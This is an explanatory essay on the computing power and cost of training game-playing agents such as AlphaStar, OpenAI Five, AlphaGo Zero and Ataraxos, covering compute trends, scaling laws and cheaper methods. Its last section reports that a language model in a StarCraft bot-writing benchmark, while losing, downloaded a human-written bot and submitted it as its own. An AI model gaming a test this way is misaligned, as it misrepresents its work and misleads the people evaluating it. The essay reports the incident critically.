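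AlphaStar's learners ran for 44 days, while OpenAI Five trained for 180 days over a period of ten months. AlphaStar also divided its computing power for updates among twelve agents, giving each about 98 petaflop/s-days. That is less than Rerun used, although the agents also needed one another as opponents.

### What did the training cost?

A widely repeated estimate for AlphaStar is $3,244,032. It appeared in The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* in November 2019, and *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by researchers at Google and the Mila institute, arrived at the same number in 2022. The sum is

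384 devices × 1,056 hours × $8 per hour = $3,244,032

where 1,056 hours is 44 days and $8 was Google's public price for renting an eight-core TPU device. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* calls the devices "chips", but it uses the price for a full device, which is correct.

This is what an outsider would have paid in rent to repeat the final run, and only for the TPUs. The sum does not include

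- the 1,800 or so processors that ran the matches
- the processors that evaluated the agents
- the first stage of training, on human games
- earlier versions and experiments, including the search for good settings
- the salaries of the people who built the system

Running the games cost OpenAI about half as much as its two groups of GPUs combined. The same ratio would add about $1.6 million to AlphaStar's bill, though StarCraft II may be cheaper or more expensive to run than Dota 2.

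DeepMind belongs to Google, so it would not have paid the public cloud price. Cottier and colleagues find that cloud prices average about twice what training costs a company that owns its hardware. They calculate the owner's cost as the value the hardware loses during training, plus electricity.

For AlphaStar, the first step is to estimate what the hardware cost to buy. Google doesn't sell TPUs, but Cottier and colleagues estimate that a third-generation chip costs the company about $5,300. They multiply this by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network that connects the servers, which brings the cost to about $10,600 per chip. AlphaStar's 384 devices contained 1,536 chips, so the system would have cost about $16 million.

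Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. If the TPUs were a year old when training began, they were worth about $12 million. In 44 days they would have lost about 4% of that, or a little under $500,000, not counting electricity. Cottier and colleagues warn that their estimates for TPUs could be off by a factor of five, but $500,000 is still a better estimate than $3.2 million of what using the TPUs cost Google. The $16 million figure is more relevant to a laboratory that would have to buy the machines.

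For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues give the shares of cost in the table above but no dollar total. They say the training required "high capital expenditure". OpenAI rented the computers from Google's cloud service, but the paper doesn't give the prices it paid, so any dollar figure would have to start from a guess about them.

### Paying more to finish sooner

OpenAI could have used fewer machines and trained for longer. Berner and colleagues tested this trade-off by changing the batch size. Every optimizer GPU contributes the same number of timesteps to an update, so a batch twice as large needs twice as many optimizer GPUs. It also needs twice as many machines to play the games and choose the moves, or the optimizers would run short of fresh data.

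A larger batch helps because each update averages over more experience. Any single fight in Dota 2 may go well or badly by luck, so averaging over many fights gives a better idea of which actions helped. In the ideal case, doubling the number of machines would halve the time needed to reach the same skill, so the total computing power used, and therefore the cost, would stay the same.

The team trained agents with different batch sizes and compared how many versions each needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating:

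speedup = versions needed with the baseline batch ÷ versions needed with the larger batch

The baseline batch was about 123,000 timesteps. Rerun's batch of 983,000 was eight times as large, and with it the agent reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast. Eight times as many machines running for 1/2.5 of the time use

8 ÷ 2.5 = 3.2

times as much computing power in total. Rerun took about two months. At the same speedup, an eighth of the machines would have needed five months, but the bill would have been less than a third as large.

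The factor of 3.2 may be too high for a complete training run. A rating of 175 is far below the 254 of the version that beat OG, and the speedup appeared to grow as the agents became more skilled. Berner and colleagues therefore suspect that the smaller system would have needed more than five months. If the speedup rose to eight, the extra machines would not increase the total amount of computing. To save money, the team also kept settings such as the learning rate the same for every batch size, and some batch sizes might have done better with different settings.

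## Did computing budgets for game-playing agents keep growing?

Computing budgets for game-playing agents stopped growing after 2019, as far as published figures show. No later game-playing agent whose total is known used as much computing power as AlphaStar, while the largest language models now use thousands of times more than AlphaStar did. Growth before 2019 was uneven. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, probably used at least as much computing power in total as the later OpenAI Five.

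### From Atari to StarCraft

DeepMind's DQN (2013) learned to play Atari console games from screen pixels. The table lists game-playing agents starting with DQN, using Epoch AI's current figures and, for the last row, a longer Epoch AI list that runs to September 2025.

| Published | Agent | Games | Operations in training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2013 | DQN | Atari | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | estimate |
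| Oct 2015 | AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Go | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | estimate |
| Jan 2016 | AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Go | 1.9 × 10²¹ | estimate |
| Aug 2017 | OpenAI's one-against-one agent | Dota 2 | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | estimate |
| Oct 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Go | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | estimate |
| Dec 2017 | AlphaZero | Go, chess, shogi | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | estimate |
| Oct 2019 | AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 1.1 × 10²³ | estimate |
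| Nov 2019 | MuZero | Go, chess, shogi, Atari | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | estimate |
| Dec 2019 | OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 6.7 × 10²² | OpenAI's count |
| July 2021 | GOAT | many small games in a 3D world | 2.4 × 10²² | estimate |
| Dec 2021 | Student of Games | chess, Go, poker, Scotland Yard | 3.7 × 10²² | estimate |
| Jan 2023 | DreamerV3 | Minecraft and others | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | estimate |

The estimates vary in quality. Epoch AI's least certain category, "speculative", allows for an error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction. Some later agents have no estimate, including DeepNash, which plays Stratego, and CICERO, which plays Diplomacy. One of them could have used more computing power than AlphaStar, though nothing published suggests it.

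AlphaStar used about 40 million times as much computing power as DQN had six years earlier, an average doubling time of 2.8 months. Nearly all of this growth came in two jumps. The first AlphaGo, less than two years after DQN, used 136,000 times as much computing power. No later system in the table passed the January 2016 AlphaGo until AlphaStar, which used almost 60 times as much. The long gap between the jumps is mostly a result of which systems Epoch AI counts.

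### Did AlphaGo Zero already exceed OpenAI Five?

In the table, AlphaGo Zero used about a hundredth as much computing power as OpenAI Five. But in 2018 OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, or about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, which is more than twice OpenAI's later count for OpenAI Five. Epoch AI also used to give a much higher figure for AlphaGo Zero. In October 2024, its *Large-Scale AI Models* counted two models from 2017 above 10²³ operations, while the current table has none from that year above that level.

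The difference comes from search. AlphaGo Zero ran its network 1,600 times to look ahead for every move in a training game, while OpenAI Five ran its network once per hero for each decision.

The published design of AlphaGo Zero makes it possible to calculate both parts. Its final network had 80 main layers. Each layer computed 256 numbers for each of the 361 points on a Go board, using 256 numbers from each of nine neighbouring points. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, one run of the network took

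80 × 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 × 2 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations

Training on a position takes about three times as much as running the network on it. AlphaGo Zero made 3.1 million updates, with 2,048 positions in each:

3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations

This is exactly Epoch AI's figure, so the current database almost certainly counts only the updates. The training games took far more. There were 29 million of them, and if a game lasted about 200 moves, choosing the moves took

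29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

In *Zero performance*, a mailing-list discussion, Go programmers found a similar imbalance. They estimated that more than 1,500 of Google's TPU chips played the games, while 64 GPUs updated the network.

| | Updating the network | Updating and choosing moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 to 3.2 × 10²³ |
| OpenAI Five | 6.7 × 10²² | about 1.3 × 10²³ |
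| AlphaStar | about 1.1 × 10²³ | about 2.0 × 10²³ |

The right-hand column is a better guide to what it would take to repeat the training, because the network can't learn without the games. By that measure, the three systems are within a factor of about 2.5 of each other, which is within the likely error. The left-hand column is more useful for comparing game agents with networks that learn from existing text or images.

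Counting only updates can also hide large changes. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noted that DeepMind's first AlphaZero paper gave 21 million games and 34 hours of training for Go, while the 2018 version gave 140 million games and 13 days. Both versions gave 700,000 updates.

### Training became simpler before it became more elaborate

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind's board-game programs needed less and less human help.

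| Program | Learned from human games | Had the rules for its search | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | yes | yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | yes | Go |
| AlphaZero | no | yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | no | no | Go, chess, shogi, Atari |

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, and its network received hand-designed information about the position, such as how many stones a move would capture. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, and its network received only the positions of the stones. MIRI (2017), an American AI safety institute, pointed out that AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play and used four TPUs. Those four chips only ran the finished program during matches, and training needed hundreds of times as many.

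AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this method with conventional chess programs, which judge positions using hand-written rules that human experts refined over decades.

MuZero removed the rules from the search. AlphaZero looks ahead by applying the rules of chess to a position, but MuZero learns three functions that do this job:

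- state = h(what the agent has observed)
- next state, reward = g(state, move)
- move probabilities, predicted result = f(state)

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and then g three times. The "state" these functions produce is a list of numbers that doesn't have to describe a board. Training only requires that the rewards, moves and results predicted from it be accurate. MuZero still needs a working copy of the game to play its training games in, and that copy also supplies the list of legal moves in the current position. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020) presents the method.

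AlphaStar and OpenAI Five didn't use search partly because nobody could supply an exact model of what would happen next. A learned model like MuZero's removes that obstacle. But both players see everything in the board games MuZero mastered, so it didn't have to account for hidden armies.

Training procedures did not get steadily more elaborate as computing budgets grew. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler procedure than AlphaGo and played far more games. Training became more complicated again with the two 2019 video-game agents, because AlphaStar went back to learning from human games and OpenAI Five had a long hand-written reward. AlphaStar used about as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero, despite its more elaborate procedure.

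### The bitter lesson

In March 2019, a month before OpenAI Five beat OG, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI research has repeatedly followed the same pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but later progress stalls and the built-in knowledge can get in the way. The breakthrough then comes from a general method that improves with more computing power. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning. The lesson is bitter because researchers would like their own insights to matter more.

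Chess and Go were among Sutton's main examples, and the path from AlphaGo to AlphaZero fits his argument well. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo without training on any human games.

OpenAI Five gives the argument some support. PPO was enough at large scale, the rule that assigned heroes to paths made little difference, and the designers expected the agent to play better without the remaining scripts.

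Sutton's bitter lesson holds that human knowledge helps in the short run but loses its value as computing power grows. DeepMind's tests of AlphaStar were too short to refute this, although agents without human data performed very poorly in them. DeepMind never reported the much longer run without human games that would test the claim. The bitter lesson is also weak as a forecast because it gives no date by which the general method should win, so a defender can explain any failure by saying that the method needed more computing power. For a team that has to build a champion within a year, built-in knowledge may well be worth having.

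How computing power is used matters a lot, even in Go. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the open-source program KataGo cut the computing power needed to train a strong Go player from scratch by a factor of 40.

### "AI and Compute"

OpenAI's 2018 survey "AI and Compute" drew wide attention to these budgets. It found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth each year. In a later addition covering 1959 to 2012, OpenAI found a doubling time of about two years, close to Moore's law, the historical rate at which chips improved.

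OpenAI attributed most of the recent growth to researchers using and paying for more chips at once, and less of it to better chips. Until about 2014, most large experiments ran on one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, most used 10 to 100, but adding more brought diminishing returns. New methods then made it useful to run many more chips in parallel. OpenAI named AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as the most visible examples.

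The chart behind the trend labels only 15 results, and four of them are game agents. AlphaGo Zero is the highest point. A simple way to see how much the trend depends on a few systems is to calculate the doubling time from AlexNet to different end points:

doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(growth in computing power)

Computing use grew 300,000 times from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That is about 18.2 doublings in about 61 months, or one every 3.3 months. The last row uses Epoch AI's current figures, and the other rows use OpenAI's estimates.

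| End point | Growth since AlexNet | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, including self-play | 300,000 times | 3.3 months |
| Google's translation system (2016) | 14,000 times | 3.5 months |
| Neural Architecture Search (2016) | 3,800 times | 4.1 months |
| Xception, an image network (2016) | 860 times | 4.9 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, updates only | 1,400 times | 5.8 months |

The evidence for fast growth extends beyond game agents, since measuring up to Google's translation system instead of AlphaGo Zero gives almost the same growth rate. However, the estimate of the translation system's computing use is uncertain, because OpenAI multiplied it by about 32 to account for the larger dataset Google used in its finished product.

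AlphaGo Zero's two rows differ only in whether they include the computing power used to choose moves during self-play. AlexNet learned from a fixed set of labelled photographs, so it needed no comparable computation. Including self-play is reasonable when measuring how much computing power a project used, but part of the rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero then reflects a change from using existing data to generating new data.

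### Could such growth last?

Cost was the main objection to expecting continued growth. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and examined how long it could continue. OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate. OpenAI believed the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, and it put the world's total spending on hardware at $1 trillion a year.

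Suppose a run in 2018 needed $5 million of hardware. To reach $1 trillion, the cost would have to grow 200,000 times. If computing power per run grows tenfold each year and chips give twice as much for the same money every two years, the cost grows about sevenfold each year:

ln(200,000) ÷ ln(7.07) ≈ 6.2 years

If computing budgets had kept growing at the same rate, one training run in 2024 would have needed as much hardware as the whole world bought in a year. Individual companies would have run out of money well before that.

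OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually slow the trend, but said it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop in the short term. Growth fell below the trend almost immediately. In 2021, alexlyzhov calculated that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every 3.4 months would have meant nearly 600 times as much.

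Sevilla and colleagues later repeated the analysis with more systems. Their results depend heavily on the period and on which systems they include:

| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2017 | all | 31 | 3.7 months |
| 2012 to early 2022 | all | 93 | 5.7 months |
| Late 2017 to early 2022 | unusually large ones | 15 | 8.7 months |

For the years OpenAI studied, "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" found nearly the same growth rate as OpenAI did. It found slower growth over a longer period and considered two explanations. Growth in general may have slowed after 2017, or a few companies may have started using far more computing power for a separate class of very large systems, which then grew more slowly from a higher starting point. The paper favored the second explanation. It also found that the trend among record-setting systems was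 much clearer without AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master. DeepMind seems to have used more computing power on Go than the general trend would predict.

Epoch AI now finds that training compute for notable AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. For the largest language models since 2020, its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year (90% range of four to six), or doubling every 5.2 months. Measured in doublings, growth has therefore settled at a little under two-thirds of OpenAI's 2018 rate, a difference that compounding makes very large over several years.

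### Scaling laws for games

A larger budget is only useful if it makes the agent better. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much better, usually a power law:

performance = constant × (computing power)ᵃ

Researchers estimate the exponent a by training many small agents with the same method and different computing budgets. They can then predict the result of a larger run before starting it.

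The first such study of AlphaZero's method appeared in 2021 and used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. It varied the board size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, along with the network and the amount of training. Once agents began to play better than random, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, enough to win roughly 95% of games against the weaker agent. This gain was similar on every board, but perfect play required about seven times as much compute with each increase in board size. Results on small boards could therefore predict results on larger ones.

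The Hex study also found that training and search during play can substitute for each other. Training an agent with ten times as much computing power made up for about 15 times less search during play. This substitution isn't possible for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, because they don't search during a match.

A study of Connect Four and Pentago followed in 2022. Its measure of strength, γ, gives the chance that agent A beats agent B:

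P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

Agents' strength grew with the number of parameters to the power of about 0.88, provided that they had enough training. With the best network size for each budget, strength grew with computing power to the power of about 0.55, so an agent with ten times the budget of another is about 3.5 times as strong and wins 78% of games between them. The best network size grows with computing power to the power of about 0.63 (0.55 ÷ 0.88), so ten times the computing power calls for a network about four times as large.

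Both games had nearly the same exponent, but on the same scale, the result for Hex corresponds to an exponent of about 1.25, more than twice as high. The rate for one game is therefore not enough to predict the rate for another.

Larger networks don't always play better. Later work on AlphaZero found that the frequency of game positions follows Zipf's law, in which the second most common position appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. Opening positions are usually the most common because every game passes through them, but in checkers and the African board game Oware, some endgame positions are also very common. In these two games, larger networks got better at the endgame positions but worse at the more important early ones, and could play worse overall.

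Researchers don't know how far such scaling laws apply to Dota 2. OpenAI researchers reported in 2023 that power laws also describe training in a one-against-one version of the game, so hidden information and fast play don't rule them out. But nobody has published a scaling law for the full game with five heroes on each side. Finding one would require many training runs with the same method, and OpenAI trained only two agents at full scale. The method has to stay the same because it also affects how well an agent plays. Rerun used a fifth of OpenAI Five's computing power and still became the better player.

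Luck can also make a single run misleading. In *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, DeepMind trained MuZero ten times on each of five Atari games, using the same method and budget each time. Scores averaged 747 on Breakout, with a standard deviation of 230, and about 237,000 on Q*bert, with a standard deviation of 193,000.

### Where the large budgets went

After 2019, the largest computing budgets went to language models. Training GPT-2, which OpenAI published in February 2019, took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, far fewer than OpenAI Five. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took 3.1 × 10²³. The largest training run with a published estimate is that of xAI's language model Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 4,500 times its estimate for AlphaStar.

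At first, most of the computing power for these models went into predicting text, which is closer to AlphaStar's imitation stage than to its league. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of their training. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, credit it for the rapid progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, provides a rare opportunity to estimate how much this extra training takes. It built its reasoning model R1 by training its general model V3 further, mainly with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's total for R1 includes the training of V3:

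4.0 × 10²⁴ − 3.4 × 10²⁴ = 6 × 10²³ operations

The additional training was about 15% of R1's total but more than five times Epoch AI's figure for AlphaStar. The figure for the additional training is the difference between two rough estimates, so the true amount could be much smaller or larger.

Spending on AI computing has continued to rise. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That covers running its models for customers as well as training them. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 33% utilisation, it could do the arithmetic of AlphaStar's 44-day league in about seven minutes, although the StarCraft games couldn't run that fast.

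Computing budgets for game-playing agents stopped growing because companies had found a way to use the computing power for something they could sell. Larger runs were still possible.

### What could a forecaster have known in 2019?

Someone who wanted to predict the largest training run of mid-2025 could have started from AlphaStar in October 2019 and assumed a constant doubling time. Grok 4 shows how well this would have worked:

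| Assumed doubling time | Forecast for July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 8 × 10²³ | about 600 times too low |
| 5.7 months (Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) | 4 × 10²⁶ | about right |
| 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | about 250 times too high |

The most accurate rate wasn't available in 2019, but a careful forecaster could still have rejected the other two. Moore's law doesn't account for companies' willingness to buy more chips, which had already driven most of the growth, and OpenAI's growth rate would have become unaffordable before 2025.

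Predicting which systems would use the computing power would have been much harder. There were signs that language models were catching up with game agents. Google's T5 used 3.3 × 10²² operations in October 2019, half as many as OpenAI Five, and Google's chatbot Meena matched AlphaStar in January 2020. But among the pre-2020 systems in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had used the most computing power, so continued growth in game agents was a natural guess.

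OpenAI Five and AlphaStar gave good evidence that agents trained with reinforcement learning could keep improving over very long training runs. They gave much less reason to expect the method to work as well outside games, where an agent often can't play millions of practice rounds and there may be no clear winner to reward.

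## Was so much scale necessary?

OpenAI and DeepMind probably did not need all the computing power they used. Rerun beat OpenAI Five with a fifth of the computing power, and agents for Stratego and Generals.io have since beaten the best human players after about a week of training on a few GPUs. But those games take much less computation to simulate, and nobody has published an agent that beats top professionals at Dota 2 or StarCraft II with so little computing power.

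### The case for scale

Berner and colleagues call scaling up existing methods the key ingredient in OpenAI Five's success. They have a good case that scale was enough, because PPO was already two years old and kept improving in games far longer than any it had been used for before. This doesn't show that scale was necessary, since a program that succeeds at a large scale might also have succeeded at a smaller one.

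Long games are hard to explore, which is a better reason to think that scale was needed. Suppose a strategy works only if the agent takes five steps in order, and it takes each one with a probability of 1 in 10. It would complete all five once in 100,000 attempts, so OpenAI's 180,000 simultaneous games would produce one or two examples per round of matches, while a single computer might take years to produce one.

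With twenty steps, though, the agent would need about 10²⁰ attempts, roughly 200 billion times the number of games OpenAI Five played, so scale alone can't solve the problem. Both projects also made the useful steps easier to find, OpenAI with detailed rewards and randomized games and DeepMind with human recordings. A team with a small budget must rely more on such help or pick a game that needs less of it.

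A rough formula shows where savings can come from:

training cost ≈ games needed × steps per game × cost per step

The cost per step includes running the game, choosing a move and updating the network.

### Simpler games and faster simulators

Clemens Winter cut all three terms by choosing a suitable game. *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Winter, 2021) describes training agents to play CodeCraft, which Winter had written years earlier. Each player commands drones that gather minerals, build more drones and fight, and sees only what is near those drones. Matches last up to five minutes, and one processor core can run 100,000 frames per second. Winter estimated from features like these that CodeCraft was about 10,000 times easier than Dota 2.

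The amount of practice the agents needed fits that estimate reasonably well. One agent learned from 125 million samples, equal to 241 days of play, while OpenAI Five played almost 70,000 times as long. Winter also used PPO, and training took hours on a single GPU.

Winter also simplified CodeCraft itself. The agents choose from 11 drone designs instead of combining parts freely, and their drones automatically shoot at the nearest enemy. The agents won 90–98% of their games against one of Winter's old scripted bots but only about 70% against another, which built a large drone that the agents had never met in training. No expert human players were available as a harder test. Although the computing bill was low, the project took two years instead of the six months Winter had planned.

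MicroRTS, a small strategy game made for AI research, produced similar results. In 2021 an agent was trained in Gym-µRTS, a version for reinforcement learning, for about 60 hours on a machine with one GPU and three processor cores. On a single map, it beat every bot it was tested against from past microRTS competitions. In 2023 Scott Goodfriend's RAISocketAI became the first agent trained by deep reinforcement learning to win the annual competition, where programs play each other and scripted bots had dominated.

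The Generals.io agent is more impressive because it beat people. In Generals.io, players spread armies across a grid and try to capture the enemy's general, with most of the map hidden. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent won 189 of 256 games against one of the two strongest human players and 32 of 50 against the other. Over two months on the public one-on-one ladder, it also came first in all ten weekly rankings.

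Much of the saving came from the simulator, which runs over 40 million frames per second on one GPU, according to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. OpenAI's entire system played Dota 2 about 91,000 times faster than real time. The game runs at 30 frames per second, so the system simulated about 2.7 million frames per second. The Generals.io simulator therefore runs about 15 times as many frames per second on one GPU as OpenAI's system did on thousands of machines, although far less happens in each frame.

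The team also halved the computation needed for each round of training by using only the samples with the highest advantage, meaning those that went best compared with the value function's prediction. This change to the algorithm doesn't obviously depend on the game.

Generals.io shows that hidden information and long-range planning don't by themselves require a huge budget. But it doesn't have Dota 2's hundred-odd heroes or StarCraft II's three races, and its best players probably face much less competition than professionals in those games.

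### Learning more from every game

KataGo, a Go program that David Wu published in 2019, learned more from each training game. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Facebook had used about 2,000 GPUs for two weeks, or roughly 50 times as much computing. Both programs play Go, so the difference isn't due to a simpler game.

One of Wu's improvements was to give the network more to predict. AlphaZero's value function learns to predict only who will win, while KataGo also predicts the final score and who will own each of the 361 points on the board. If a player loses a game because of one corner, the result records only the loss, but the ownership map also shows that the other three corners went well. When Wu removed these extra predictions, the program needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

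Wu also varied the amount of search. KataGo plays most training moves after a quick search, which produces more finished games for the value function to learn from. It searches deeply on a random minority of moves and trains the policy only on those. This way of saving computation depends on search, so OpenAI Five and AlphaStar could not have used it.

DreamerV3, a DeepMind agent from 2023, reduces the need for real play in another way. It learns a model that predicts what will happen next in a game, then trains its policy on play simulated by that model. It learned without human recordings to mine diamonds in Minecraft, a task that requires a long series of tools and materials. Training took about nine days on one GPU and 100 million steps, or 58 days of game time.

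The designers did help the agent by rewarding it for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond and by making blocks break faster than in the normal game. The task also has no opponent, whereas a model of Dota 2 would have to predict what five opposing players will do, and their behaviour changes as the agent improves.

### Searching during play

Pluribus, a poker program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, trained without any GPUs. In 2019 it beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 10,000 hands. Its basic strategy took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. Training only has to produce a rough strategy because Pluribus searches for a better one during a hand, based on the situation it is in.

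A poker hand is short, and an opponent's hidden cards can be only one of 1,326 possible pairs. In Stratego, each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces, which can be arranged in about 10³³ ways, and a game can last up to 2,000 moves. DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego in 2022 at great expense but did not reach the level of the best players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that their agent, Ataraxos, reached that level for a few thousand dollars.

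InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), which relays reporting by Ars Technica, states that the main network trained on 16 GPUs for a week. A second network trained on four GPUs for four days to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved. That totals 128 GPU-days, or about 3,100 GPU-hours, which fits the stated cost if a GPU rents for one or two dollars an hour.

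To choose a move, Ataraxos uses the second network to generate likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, then simulates the results of candidate moves in those arrangements. This deals with one of the obstacles that kept AlphaStar from searching, because a program can plan using good guesses about the position instead of exact knowledge of it.

Besides using search, the Ataraxos team made training more efficient. They wrote a simulator that plays millions of moves per second on GPUs, and they made large changes to the policy early in training and smaller ones later to keep self-play from cycling through the same strategies. Ataraxos played 163 million training games, about 1/34 as many as DeepNash. These figures don't show how much each method contributed, so it is unclear how strong Ataraxos would be without search.

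Ataraxos's result is solid. The program beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. According to the Ataraxos team's archive of the games, it used a fixed strategy throughout, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. InternetUA reports that the same design also beat three world champions at Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego, and the best bots at the card game dou dizhu. The method isn't limited to Stratego, though players take turns in all of these games.

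The table compares the training runs. GPU-days are only a rough measure, because newer GPUs do much more work per day.

| Agent | Game | Accelerators × time | Strongest opponents beaten | Main savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter's agents | CodeCraft | 1 GPU for hours | scripted bots | simpler game, fast simulator |
| Gym-µRTS | microRTS | 2.5 GPU-days | competition bots | simpler game |
| DreamerV3 | Minecraft | 9 GPU-days | none | learned model |
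| Generals.io agent | Generals.io | 28 GPU-days | two strongest humans | fast simulator, choice of samples |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | 128 GPU-days | four-time world champion | search, fast simulator, training method |
| KataGo | Go | under 570 GPU-days | ELF OpenGo | better training targets |
| Pluribus | Poker | no GPUs, 517 processor-core-days | professionals | search, short games |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 17,000 TPU-device-days | Grandmaster players | |
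| Rerun | Dota 2 | 30,000 GPU-days for updates alone | OpenAI Five | settled design |

### A Warcraft III agent trained on one desktop

In October 2026 the Reddit user ToraxXx presented an agent for Warcraft III, a commercial strategy game much closer to StarCraft II than the research games are. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that the agent wins 90% of its games against "insane", the strongest built-in opponent. That opponent can see the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate.

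ToraxXx trained the agent on one desktop computer. Like OpenAI Five, the agent receives numbers such as unit positions and health instead of images. ToraxXx also credited a faster simulation, though according to Voss the post doesn't fully describe how the simulation worked.

The training program adjusted the built-in opponent's income to keep the agent's win rate near 50%. This is a sensible way to save computing power, because an agent that nearly always loses has few successes to learn from, and one that nearly always wins learns little from most games.

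It also makes the 90% less informative. Voss describes the method as self-play, but the program could balance the games this way only if the agent also practised against the built-in opponent. The final test was therefore against a stronger or weaker version of an opponent whose habits the agent had already learned. Unlike a professional, a scripted opponent won't change its strategy after repeatedly losing the same way.

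AlphaStar's Protoss imitation network almost always beat StarCraft II's elite bot, yet on Battle.net the imitation networks were rated about 2,350 points below the final agents. That result isn't directly comparable with one against Warcraft III's insane opponent, which has advantages the elite bot lacks. Still, a 90% win rate against a built-in opponent could reflect anything from decent amateur play to something much better.

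### Language models that write bots

Another approach is to have a language model write an ordinary rule-based program that plays the game, instead of training a network to play it. Kai McPheeters tests this with StarSkirmish, a contest in Brood War, the expansion to the original StarCraft. Each model gets an hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. It can run practice games, read reports on them and revise the code.

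OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place in the first round of *StarSkirmish Bench*, on 26 September 2026 (McPheeters, 2026). Astra was clearly ahead in the next round, on 15 October. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) ran each model five times, and each resulting bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of them competitive bots written by people.

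Even Astra's bots won only 7% of their games, about 19 of 270, against the three best human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. The models that practised most against strong opponents generally did best, which suggests that feedback from practice games matters as well as knowledge of StarCraft. McPheeters acknowledges that the one-hour limit holds the models back, but also points out that real bot tournaments are harder than the test, which uses only three maps and one race.

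On 2 October, between the two rounds, viewers were watching Astra compete with Claude and a bot called Pluto. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that Astra was losing when it downloaded Stardust and substituted it for the bot it had been writing. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code, let it continue, and said a few hours later that it could now beat top-tier bots.

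If that is right, Astra does much better than 7% when it has more time, but a brief remark during a live event is weaker evidence than the 270 games. For the October round, McPheeters turned off web access so the models could not download a rival's bot. A win rate alone can also mislead, because in that incident Stardust's wins would have counted as Astra's.

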